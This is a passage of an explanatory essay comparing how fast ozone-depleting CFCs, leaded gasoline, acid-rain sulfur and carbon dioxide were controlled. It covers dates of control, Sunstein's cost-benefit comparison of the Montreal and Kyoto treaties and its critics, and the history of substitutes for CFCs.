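# Why ozone depletion, leaded gasoline and acid rain were governed faster than climate change

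## Four pollutants and how long each took to control

Industry spread chlorofluorocarbons, tetraethyl lead, sulfur dioxide and carbon dioxide widely during the twentieth century, and governments began to restrict them in its last third. World consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, fell by nine tenths within about fifteen years of the first treaty against them. No country sells leaded gasoline for cars any more, and the United States and much of Europe have cut the sulfur that causes acid rain by around nine tenths. But emissions of carbon dioxide, the main cause of climate change, are about two thirds higher than in 1990. Economists, political scientists and historians have proposed many reasons for the difference. Their explanations are also relevant to advanced AI, another profitable technology whose risks may fall on people who have no say in it.

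### What the substances are and how they do harm

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the team that developed CFCs in 1928. Refrigerators of the time ran on gases such as ammonia and methyl chloride, which could poison a household when they leaked. The new compounds were neither flammable nor toxic, and manufacturers later put them in spray cans, foams, air conditioners and the baths that clean circuit boards. The trouble comes from the same stability that made CFCs safe indoors. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks the molecule down, so air currents eventually carry it into the stratosphere. There, as NOAA (2026), the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, explains in its report on the 2026 ozone hole, ultraviolet light breaks the compound apart and frees the chlorine. The chlorine then enters a two-step cycle with ozone (O₃):

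Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom can repeat the cycle many times, destroying many thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a harmless compound. Cloud particles in the very cold air over Antarctica make the destruction much faster, which is why the hole opens there. The ozone layer lies 15 to 30 kilometers up and absorbs UV-B, the band of ultraviolet light that Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) links to skin cancer. UV-B also causes cataracts and damages crops and plankton.

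Midgley had found in 1921 that a small dose of tetraethyl lead stops engine knock, the mistimed explosion of fuel in the cylinder that wastes power and wears out the engine. The lead leaves the exhaust as fine dust, which everyone nearby breathes. Small children also swallow it because they play on the ground and put their hands in their mouths, and they absorb a larger share of what they swallow than adults do. In their bodies, lead takes the place of calcium, including in signaling between nerve cells, while their brains are still forming connections. Children with more lead in their blood score lower on IQ tests and have more trouble with attention, and researchers have found no level below which these effects stop.

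Sulfur dioxide is a byproduct of burning coal and heavy oil and of smelting copper and nickel ores, because the sulfur in these materials combines with oxygen. Over hours or days in the air, the gas turns into sulfuric acid and fine sulfate particles, which the wind can carry for hundreds of kilometers before they fall with rain or snow. Soil rich in limestone neutralizes the acid, but the thin soils over granite in southern Norway, Sweden, eastern Canada and the Adirondack mountains of New York cannot. There the acid runs into lakes, carrying dissolved aluminum that clogs the gills of fish. In the most acid water, fish eggs do not hatch. People who breathe the sulfate particles also suffer more heart and lung disease.

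Carbon dioxide comes from burning coal, oil and gas, making cement and clearing forests. It is harmless to breathe at outdoor concentrations. It lets sunlight in but absorbs part of the infrared radiation that carries heat away from the Earth, so the surface warms until incoming and outgoing energy balance again. Its concentration in 2026 is about 427.7 parts per million, 54 percent above the pre-industrial level, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the latest annual carbon account from an international group of scientists.

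Rain clears sulfur from the air within days, so halving sulfur emissions soon halves the acid that falls. But much of the carbon dioxide emitted today will still be in the air in a century, and some of it in a thousand years. Warming therefore depends on total emissions over time. The central estimate of the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the current 43 billion tonnes a year adds roughly 0.02°C annually. Halving emissions would halve the rate of warming, but the temperature would keep rising. CFCs are more like carbon dioxide than sulfur in this respect because they persist for decades, and the ozone layer's recovery still depends on old ones decaying.

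### The dates

For each pollutant, the table shows when the first serious warning came, when governments first acted and when emissions fell. The last two columns use governments' reports to the United Nations for CFCs, US Environmental Protection Agency inventories for lead and sulfur dioxide, and the Global Carbon Project's accounts for carbon dioxide.

| Pollutant and measure | First credible scientific warning | First binding national control | First binding international control | Down by about half | Down by nine tenths |
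|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs (world consumption, from 1986) | 1974 | 1978, United States and Sweden (spray cans) | 1987, Montreal Protocol | about 1993 | about 2001 |
| Lead (US emissions, from 1970) | 1922–25 | 1971, West Germany | 1978, European Community directive | about 1978 | about 1985 |
| Sulfur dioxide (US emissions, from 1980) | 1872 near cities, 1967 across borders | 1968, Japan | 1985, Helsinki Protocol | about 2006 | about 2018 |
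| Carbon dioxide (world emissions) | 1965 | 1990, Finland (carbon tax) | 1997, Kyoto Protocol | not reached | not reached |

Several of these entries are debatable. The warning about CFCs clearly dates from 1974, when the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone. British scientists reported the Antarctic hole eleven years later. The CFC figures are for consumption, which fell from about 1.1 million tonnes in 1986 to about 110,000 in 2001. Emissions fell later because old refrigerators and foams keep leaking for decades.

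For carbon dioxide, the warning came in 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers said that burning fossil fuel could change the climate. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated the warming effect in 1896, but he expected it to be beneficial. Finland's carbon tax is a mild form of control. If control means a limit on emissions, the date might instead be 2005, when the European Union capped what its power plants and factories could emit.

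There has never been a worldwide treaty on leaded gasoline. The 1978 directive in the lead row bound only the nine members of the European Community.

### Where the clock starts

Whether leaded gasoline was controlled quickly depends heavily on the starting date. Public health scientists raised the alarm in 1922, before it went on sale. In October 1924, workers making the lead additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and five of them died. New York City and a few other places banned the fuel. The US Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925, the manufacturer suspended sales, and a committee of experts spent some months examining garage workers and drivers. In January 1926 the committee reported that it saw no good grounds for banning the fuel, though it asked for further study. Sales resumed and grew for more than four decades.

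US lead emissions fell by nine tenths within about twelve years of the first federal limits on lead in gasoline, set in 1973. Other countries followed at different times, and Algeria, the last to sell leaded fuel for cars, stopped in July 2021. Small piston-engine aircraft still burn leaded fuel in many countries. Controlling leaded gasoline therefore took about twelve years, counting from the first US limits to the drop in US emissions, or almost a century, counting from the first warning to the end of leaded car fuel worldwide.

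Only thirteen years passed between the 1974 warning about CFCs and the treaty, but the damage began before the warning. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* used model simulations to estimate when human-caused ozone loss first stood out from natural variation. In the upper stratosphere, it already did between 1950 and 1964, when the trend was about eleven times the size of the background noise. Nobody knew about the loss then, so policy can explain only the delay from 1974 onward.

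Sulfur was slow to control by almost any measure. Robert Angus Smith, a chemist who inspected alkali works for the British government, was writing about "acid rain" in 1872. In 1967, the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén argued that sulfur from Britain and central Europe was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. The United States passed a strong Clean Air Act in 1970, but its sulfur emissions did not fall to half their 1980 level until about 2006. They fell most steeply after Congress set up an allowance trading program for power plants in 1990. Parts of Europe acted sooner. China's emissions rose until the mid-2000s, then fell steeply.

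These dates weaken the usual contrast between the three successes and the one failure. Britain cut its greenhouse gas emissions by about half in the 33 years from 1990 to 2023, while American sulfur dioxide emissions took 36 years to halve after the 1970 act. The British figure somewhat overstates the country's progress because it leaves out emissions from making imported goods, but it shows that a willing government can cut greenhouse gases about as fast as the United States cut sulfur dioxide. Carbon dioxide differs from the other pollutants at the global level, where emissions have not halved, whatever starting date is chosen. Scandinavian lakes could recover once a few dozen European countries had acted, whereas the climate responds to the combined emissions of every country.

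### The climate record to late 2026

Governments adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992 to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but it set no numerical limit for any country. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits for industrial countries, which agreed to bring their combined emissions about 5 percent below the 1990 level for 2008 to 2012. Developing countries, including China, took on no targets. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, missed its target by a wide margin and withdrew.

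The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced negotiated limits with pledges that each country writes for itself. Countries must report on their progress but have no legal duty to meet their pledges. Because the terms were looser, almost every country joined. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on January 27, 2026. Earlier that month, President Donald Trump had also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention. That withdrawal takes effect one year after the United Nations receives formal notice.

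Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement were about 23 billion tonnes in 1990. The Global Carbon Project projects 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, 0.4 percent less than in 2025. Falls are rare, but the margin of error includes a small rise. Enerdata's *Global Carbon Budget projects 0.4% decline in global fossil CO2 emissions* (2026) gives the range as a fall of 1.5 percent to a rise of 0.6 percent. The Global Carbon Project declines to call this a peak. Emissions from coal are up 0.6 percent, while those from oil are down 1.9 percent, probably because the conflict in Iran disrupted supply and raised prices, which makes the overall fall a poor guide to future emissions.

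Adding the carbon from deforestation, forest damage and peat fires turns the small fall into a small rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes. Katz-Rosene (2026) points out in *Humanity on track to emit more CO2 in 2026 than ever before* that this makes 2026 the highest year on record. At this rate, the 150 billion tonnes that the world can still emit before warming reaches 1.5°C will last less than four years.

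The Global Carbon Project expects emissions from fossil fuels to fall in 2026 by 1.5 percent in the European Union, 1.3 percent in the United States, 1 percent in Japan and 0.9 percent in China, which produces 32 percent of the world's total. It expects India's to rise by 4.4 percent. The European Union's net greenhouse gas emissions have been falling for a long time and are now more than a third below their 1990 level. American carbon dioxide emissions are about a fifth below their 2005 level. China's decline is new and follows two years of slow growth.

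Growth in total global carbon dioxide emissions has also slowed, from 1.7 percent a year in the previous decade to 0.3 percent a year over the past decade. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the increase in energy demand. Carbon dioxide emissions in 2026 appear to be near their peak, roughly where CFCs were in the late 1980s, but by then governments had already agreed to cut CFCs by half, which they have not done for carbon dioxide.

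### How far the ozone layer has recovered

At the November 2026 meeting of the Montreal Protocol countries, the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, reported that 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out. But since about 2000, the load of these substances over Antarctica has fallen only about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's release *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

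A single year is a poor measure of progress because weather strongly affects the ozone hole. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA attributed to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over the pole. The hole could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometers larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their levels in 2000.

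If current policies stay in place, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 values by about 2040 over most of the world, by 2045 over the Arctic and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment. The full text of the next one is scheduled for the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

Newer research points to a later recovery. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, or raw material for other chemicals, because negotiators expected only 0.5 percent to leak and feedstock use to decline. Instead, that use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann et al., 2026) estimates that about 3.6 percent leaks and that, if this continues, recovery in the middle latitudes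 will come about seven years later, with a range of six to eleven. The University of Bristol's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* puts the new recovery date at about 2073.

That date does not contradict WMO's 2040, which is for the ozone itself. The later date starts from 2066, when scientists expect chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere to return to their 1980 level. The 2006 assessment put that return at 2049, as the University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* recounts. Part of the shift since then came from better knowledge of how long the gases last, rather than from changes in behavior.

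### The candidate explanations

Nine explanations for the difference in speed recur in the literature, and several of them could be true at once.

- The countries that mattered most expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if others did nothing, and did not expect the same of carbon dioxide.
- Industry had substitutes for CFCs, or could develop them soon, while fossil fuels had no equally good replacement.
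- Lead ruins catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust, so carmakers themselves came to need unleaded fuel.
- Cutting the first three pollutants cost little compared with the size of the economy, and cutting carbon dioxide looked expensive.
- A small number of firms made the world's CFCs and tetraethyl lead, whereas billions of people and companies burn fossil fuels.
- Scientists could trace the harm from the first three pollutants to particular products or smokestacks more convincingly than they could trace a flood or a heat wave to anyone's emissions.
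- Those who paid for cleaner air and a thicker ozone layer were largely the people who benefited, while much of the harm from carbon dioxide falls on other countries and later generations.
- A few countries restricted CFCs, lead and sulfur at home before any treaty required it, which proved that it could be done and gave their industries a reason to want the same rules for everyone.
- The ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and paid poorer countries to comply, and the climate treaties have no comparable penalty for staying out.

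## What each country stood to gain or lose

Self-interest is the simplest of these explanations. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that it was the main reason the United States led efforts to secure the Montreal Protocol but refused to join the Kyoto Protocol. For Americans, the expected benefits of protecting the ozone layer far exceeded the costs, whereas Kyoto looked expensive and seemed likely to bring them little benefit. The party in power mattered less. Ronald Reagan was not enthusiastic about environmental regulation, but he signed the Montreal treaty, and the Senate approved it unanimously. Bill Clinton's negotiators asked for weaker targets at Kyoto than the Europeans wanted. A few months before Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

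Sunstein's ozone figures come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in 1985 dollars. EPA estimated that the treaty would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits and cost it $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion, still about 65 times the cost.

### How skin cancer came to trillions of dollars

EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) projected that, without controls, the use of CFCs and of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, would grow until 2050 and then level off. Half of the ozone layer would be gone by 2100. EPA estimated that the extra ultraviolet light reaching the ground would cause 178 million more cases of the common, usually curable skin cancers, 890,000 more melanomas and about 3.7 million deaths among Americans born before 2075.

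EPA put a dollar value on deaths by multiplying their number by the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. It valued the avoided cancers at between $1.4 trillion and $3.5 trillion, depending on how strict the controls were. It valued every other benefit far lower, with saved crops at no more than $28 billion, saved fish at no more than $7 billion and avoided cataracts at no more than $3 billion.

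Most of these deaths lay many decades ahead, so the estimated benefit of preventing them depended heavily on the discount rate, the percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed. At 2 percent, a dollar of benefit a century away counts for about 14 cents today. At 10 percent, the rate the White House budget office then prescribed for most federal projects, it counts for less than a hundredth of a cent. EPA chose a low rate, which Sunstein concedes implies some altruism toward future generations, though only toward future Americans.

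If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed ozone loss. In the projections that Sunstein cites, the world loses 15.7 percent of its ozone by 2050 with no controls, 10.4 percent if only the United States cuts, and 1.9 percent under the treaty. By 2100, American cuts alone reduce the loss only from 50 percent to 49, because growing use in other countries offsets most of their effect. The delay would still have spared a great many Americans harm, which is why it was worth over a trillion dollars, but the United States had good reason to want other countries to join the treaty.

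### The same calculation for Kyoto

For Kyoto, Sunstein used estimates from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, who published a combined model of the climate and the economy in 2000. In 1990 dollars, the treaty would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. If the United States complied alone, it would pay the same and gain roughly nothing. The cost estimate assumes that industrial countries could trade emission permits among themselves. A ban on trading would raise the cost to $852 billion. Worldwide trading would lower it to $91 billion, but the United States would still lose more than it gained.

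The benefits were small partly because the treaty was weak. It required modest emissions cuts from rich countries and none from developing countries, and Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to lower the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C. They also estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost the United States only 0.45 percent of its national income, compared with 2.8 percent for the richer European countries and 4.9 percent for India. China would lose 0.22 percent, and Russia would gain. By these estimates, the United States and China, whose cooperation mattered most, had little reason to cooperate.

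Self-interest also helps explain which countries joined Kyoto. The protocol allowed Russia to emit as much as it had in 1990, although its emissions had already fallen by about 30 percent, so it could sell permits for cuts it had made unintentionally. Germany's emissions had fallen by 10 percent by 1997 and Britain's by 5 percent, but within the European Union's shared target they accepted cuts of 21 and 12.5 percent. Sunstein makes a similar point about them as about Russia, which is too harsh because it assumes that each accepted a cut of only 8 percent. His own table of European emissions records the higher targets.

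Sunstein acknowledges a gap in this argument. By Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates, Kyoto was a net loss for the world of between $119 billion and $242 billion, while Montreal was a large net gain. A government that cared equally about everyone on Earth would therefore have made the same two choices as a selfish one. Because the figures alone cannot show that the United States acted out of self-interest, Sunstein has to rely on what American officials and senators argued about at the time, which was mostly the effect on Americans.

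### When acting alone pays

Many accounts describe climate politics as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had cooperated. The table compares American net benefits under the two treaties, in billions of dollars, with an invented prisoner's dilemma between two identical countries. In the invented case, a cut costs the country that makes it 4 and gives each country a benefit of 3.

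| Who makes the cuts | Montreal | Kyoto | Invented prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The United States (or country A) alone | +1,352 | −325 | −1 |
| Everyone | +3,554 | −313 | +2 |
| Everyone except the United States (or country A) | no estimate | at most +12 | +3 |

Country A in the last column loses 1 if it cuts emissions alone, because it gives up 4 to gain 3. If country B is already cutting, A gets 2 by cutting too and 3 by not cutting. A therefore does better by not cutting, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so neither cuts and both get 0, though each would get 2 if both cut. A treaty that binds both countries to cut solves the problem.

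EPA estimated that carrying out the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States $1,373 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, a net gain of $1,352 billion, even if no other country followed. It did not estimate what the United States would gain by leaving the cuts to other countries. That would have been the better choice only if American cuts added less than $21 billion to the benefits the country got from everyone else's, which is hard to believe when they were worth $1,373 billion alone.

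Kyoto was worse than a prisoner's dilemma. Even if every other country kept its word, the United States ended up $313 billion poorer than if there had been no treaty, so no promise from the others could have made joining worthwhile. (The 12 in the bottom row is a ceiling. It rests on Sunstein's rough assumption that American cuts by themselves would bring Americans nothing.)

Suppose *N* similar countries can each make a cut that costs *c* and brings every country a benefit of *b*. A country gains by acting alone if *b* > *c*. If *b* < *c* < *Nb*, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* > *Nb*, no country should make the cut. Sunstein places climate change as a whole in the second case, and thinks a treaty with worldwide permit trading and commitments from developing countries would leave most countries better off.

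Some countries had different interests from the United States on ozone. European governments wanted only a freeze on CFCs when the United States was asking for a 95 percent cut. Developing countries used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators, and many had populations whose darker skin protected them from skin cancer, the main harm in EPA's calculation. They joined in return for money and extra time to comply, and the treaty's trade penalties made it costly to stay out. The economist Eugenie Dugoua has found that the treaty itself also helped bring down the cost of cutting CFCs.

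### Pushers, draggers and the countries in between

If self-interest explains the United States' position, it should explain other countries' positions too. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, describe a way to predict any government's position in a negotiation from how badly the pollution harms its country, which they call ecological vulnerability, and how much the country would have to pay to cut emissions.

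| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low abatement cost | Bystander: little to gain, but little to lose | Pusher: demands strict rules |
| High abatement cost | Dragger: resists strict rules | Intermediate: wants protection but balks at the price |

Countries can move between categories. Cheaper technology or payments from abroad may turn an intermediate into a pusher. News of damage at home has a similar effect. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how sick their forests were.

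The two political scientists first tested the scheme in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (1994), measuring each country's abatement cost as a share of its national income. For ozone, most countries behaved as predicted. For acid rain in Europe, only the pushers did. Governments in the other three categories mostly did little, whatever the scheme predicted. Members of the same government can also disagree about their country's interests. Britain's environment department was willing to sign the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulfur, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it.

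The scheme predicted countries' positions less well on climate change. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that the political scientist Ian Rowlands scored 24 countries on vulnerability and cost, predicted whether each would be active, passive or obstructive, and was right about 11. Random guesses among the three answers would have been right about eight times. They also describe Yasuko Kawashima's interviews with experts in five industrial countries. In Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the evidence on damage or cost. Britain and Japan had also responded to pressure from other governments. Sunstein describes a similar puzzle in California, which passed a law in 2006 to return its emissions to 1990 levels by 2020, although it could not expect any noticeable effect on its own climate. Its voters cared about the issue, its governor was running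 for reelection, and supporters hoped that others would follow.

A country's vulnerability and costs therefore seem to work best as a first guess at its position, especially where the differences between countries are large and well known, as they were for ozone. For climate change, governments were guessing at both their vulnerability and their costs.

### Whether the numbers drove the decisions

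In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, the sociologist Reiner Grundmann (2012) accused Sunstein of rewriting history. In his account, a coalition of officials and scientists at EPA, NASA, the State Department and elsewhere won strict controls despite White House resistance, and cost-benefit analysis was not the reason for the American position. American CFC makers, already regulated at home, wanted their European competitors to face the same rules.

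The dates lend this objection some support. EPA finished its analysis in August 1988, almost a year after the treaty was signed and more than four months after the Senate approved it. Even the preliminary version came three months after the signing, so the $3,575 billion figure cannot have persuaded the Reagan administration to sign. EPA included the case of the United States acting alone only for comparison.

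But the White House had an earlier study, *Ozone Background Paper* (1987), a memorandum from the president's Council of Economic Advisers dated four months before the signing. In it, Thomas Moore estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths from skin cancer. He valued these lives at roughly $1.3 trillion, about 100 times the cost, which he put at no more than $13 billion. A further cut of 30 percent also looked worthwhile, by a smaller margin. In the book that Grundmann cites as the standard history, Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, called the council's study a "major break" in the fight within the administration. Stephen DeCanio, who had worked on the council's staff, reached a similar conclusion in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration* (2003).

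Both sides are partly right. The coalition proposed strict controls for reasons that had little to do with Moore's calculations, and Congress had authorized the regulation of CFCs ten years earlier, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The calculations then helped the coalition win an argument with the budget office that it might otherwise have lost.

Daniel Magraw, a government official for most of the 1990s, argued in *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (2008) that ozone depletion and climate change are too different to compare. Far more activities cause warming, and scientists knew far less about how much there would be, where it would do harm and whether it might set off something drastic, such as a shutdown of the Gulf Stream. Kyoto was also meant as a first step. Developing countries had refused to accept limits until rich ones showed that they would cut, so counting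 only the treaty's direct effect on temperature leaves out its main purpose. Magraw considered the cost-benefit figures for Kyoto too speculative to be meaningful and, from his own experience, did not think they had shaped American policy. He blamed a Congress hostile to regulation, a Senate that would not ratify environmental treaties, and the oil ties of George W. Bush's administration. When a staff member asked Bush why he would not sign, he reportedly answered that it "wouldn't be cool."

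Sunstein had anticipated some of this. He assumes only that senators had a rough, widely shared sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little, not that they had read Nordhaus and Boyer. Bush's oil ties cannot explain the 1997 vote, when every Democrat present took the same side. Magraw is right, though, that the Senate voted on a resolution and never on the treaty, which neither Clinton nor Bush submitted. His point about the first step is harder to answer, because nobody knows what China and India would have done if the United States had gone ahead.

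Even a poor estimate can show whether a treaty's benefits exceed its costs if the gap is wide enough. Even if EPA had overstated the ozone treaty's benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs. For Kyoto to break even for the United States, its benefits would have had to be 27 times larger than Nordhaus and Boyer estimated, or about eight times larger with worldwide emissions trading. Errors that large are unusual, but they are possible in climate economics.

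### Estimates that keep moving

Peter Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and his colleague Terry Dinan agreed with Sunstein that perceived national costs and benefits matter. But in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2008), they objected to the damage figures, in which Nordhaus and Boyer had converted a small chance of catastrophe into a modest but certain loss, which hides the main reason to cut emissions. People insure their houses against fire even though they expect to lose money on the insurance. If Americans thought of climate policy the same way, their government might accept costs that the average damage would not justify. Orszag and Dinan also doubted Sunstein's remedy, because giving China enough permits to win its consent would leave fewer for the United States and make the treaty an even worse bargain for Americans.

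In April 1991, the EPA sharply raised its figures for ozone loss and projected 200,000 additional American deaths from skin cancer over the next half century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Loss Figures Sharply Raised; 200,000 More Deaths Likely*. The agency later put the benefits of its ozone rules at between $8 trillion and $32 trillion. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, called this a gross exaggeration in *EPA's $32 Trillion Negligible Risk* because nobody had measured the predicted long-term rise in ultraviolet light. That is weak evidence against the estimate, since the EPA was predicting what would happen without controls, and the controls went ahead.

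Since 2010, the US government has tried to keep an official estimate of the damage from each additional ton of carbon dioxide, known as the social cost of carbon. Analysts run a model of the economy and climate twice, once with a little extra carbon dioxide, and add up the discounted difference in damage. The estimates have varied enormously. The table gives the main official values, which use slightly different price levels and emission years.

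| Date | Dollars per ton of carbon dioxide | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | about 21 | worldwide | 3 percent |
| 2013 | about 37 | worldwide | 3 percent |
| 2017–2020 | about 1 to 7 | United States only | 7 and 3 percent |
| 2021 | 51 | worldwide | 3 percent |
| 2023 (EPA) | 190 | worldwide | 2 percent |
| 2025 onward | none for most purposes | – | – |

Better science explains part of the rise to $190, and the lower discount rate explains much of the rest. The estimate collapsed in 2017 because Donald Trump's first administration, using the same models, counted only harm within the United States and added a discount rate of 7 percent. At the unchanged rate of 3 percent, a ton did about $7 of damage to Americans and about $50 to the world. A cut that cost $30 a ton would therefore have been a net gain for the world but a net loss for the United States if it acted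 alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

In 2025, Trump's second administration told agencies to stop putting a dollar value on climate damage unless a law required it. In February 2026, EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which was the legal basis for its limits on car emissions. EPA estimates that dropping those limits will save Americans money. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, projects that Americans will instead lose more than $700 billion over about 25 years. A later article in the same series estimates that repealing the car and power plant standards will also cause about $780 billion of harm through ordinary air pollution. Most of that harm will fall on people who live near American roads and power stations, so it belongs in the calculation even if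 the United States considers only its own interests.

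## Whether substitutes for CFCs came before or after the treaty

EPA's low estimate of the ozone treaty's cost depended on what industry could use in place of CFCs. According to a popular account, substitutes were ready when governments met in Montreal. Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, and the New York Times reported in 2002 that substitutes had been "readily available". But Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the treaty pushed industry into work that had seemed impossible two years earlier. Dugoua quotes both sides in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2023; published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025) and tests their claims against patents and scientific papers. If the substitutes came first, governments facing other pollutants may have to wait for technology before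 they can agree on strict limits, but not if the treaty brought the substitutes about.

### What each use could switch to

CFC-12, the main refrigerant, is a carbon atom bonded to two chlorine and two fluorine atoms. Replacing one chlorine with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, a hydrochlorofluorocarbon. Replacing both gives HFC-32, a hydrofluorocarbon, which has no chlorine to release. The hydrogen makes these molecules less durable, so most of them break down before they reach the ozone layer. Tonne for tonne, HCFC-22 destroys about 5 percent as much ozone as CFC-12. Chemists looked for replacements mostly in these two families because molecules built like CFCs tend to behave like them in refrigerators and foams.

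In October 1988, thirteen months after the treaty was signed, specialists from companies, universities and governments met in The Hague to compare alternatives to CFCs. The table draws on the United Nations Environment Programme's record of that meeting, *Executive Summaries of the Presentations* (1988), and on its *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), which condensed the work of several hundred experts.

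| Use | Share of world CFC use | Alternatives on sale in 1987 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | about 25 percent | propane, butane, pump sprays, roll-ons | a propellant for asthma inhalers and some industrial sprays |
| Foams | about 25 percent | hydrocarbons or HCFC-22 for food packaging; thicker fiberglass for walls | an equally good gas for insulating foam |
| Cleaning of electronics, metal and clothes | about 16 percent | water-based cleaners, alcohols and other solvents for many jobs | tests and approval for demanding work such as military electronics |
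| Refrigeration and air conditioning | about 25 percent | ammonia for large plants, HCFC-22 for home air conditioners | a safe fluid for home refrigerators and cars |

Spray cans had the cheapest alternatives to CFCs. Propane and butane cost much less, although they are flammable and companies had to spend money on safer filling plants. After the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, production of CFCs for sprays fell by 95 percent, according to GAO's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1989), a report by Congress's auditors. In the European Community, where the change was voluntary, spray makers had cut their use by only 30 percent since 1976. A cheaper substitute had been on sale there for a decade without displacing CFCs, so the treaty could reduce CFC use even where a substitute already existed.

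How easily foam makers could replace CFCs depended on the product. American producers of egg cartons and takeaway boxes could switch to HCFC-22 in their existing factories at no extra cost, and they promised to stop using CFCs by the end of 1988. Makers of cushions and mattresses saw no obvious solution for their lightest foams, because the best-known alternative, methylene chloride, faced restrictions as a workplace hazard. In insulation, the gas trapped in the foam slows the flow of heat, so a poor substitute means higher electricity bills. Among the candidates, HCFC-141b was slightly flammable and HCFC-123 damaged plastics, and safety tests on both were unfinished.

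Electronics firms used CFC-113 to wash solder residue off circuit boards. DuPont tested a promising new solvent for them but found it was highly toxic to laboratory animals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, used a million kilograms of CFC-113 a year and planned to halve that within three years. It was trying water, solvents made from plants, and fluxes that leave little residue. In *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's strategy, Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) found that the electronics industry soon switched to washing with water or to soldering that needed no cleaning. As a result, DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business.

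CFCs were harder to replace in cooling. Large food warehouses could use ammonia, which is poisonous but manageable for trained staff, and most home air conditioners already ran on HCFC-22. But refrigerators and car air conditioners needed a nonflammable, nontoxic fluid. The leading candidate, HFC-134a, required new lubricating oils and made refrigerators 5 or 6 percent less efficient in early tests. An engineer from Philips, the Dutch electronics company, did not expect it to be in full use before about 1994.

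UNEP's experts concluded in 1989 that the world could cut its CFC use by half at little or no net cost. Their cost estimates for eliminating the other half varied widely because that depended on chemicals companies were still testing. The popular account that substitutes came before the treaty is therefore roughly right about the 50 percent cut governments agreed to in 1987, but wrong about the complete phase-out that followed.

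### Known on paper, not ready to sell

Patents on HCFCs and HFCs, the chemicals that eventually replaced CFCs in refrigerators and insulation, go back to the 1930s. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had identified several possible substitutes by the late 1970s, but Maxwell and Briscoe report that all of them looked either too toxic or too costly. Manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and they stopped the research around 1981, when there was little sign of further regulation. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

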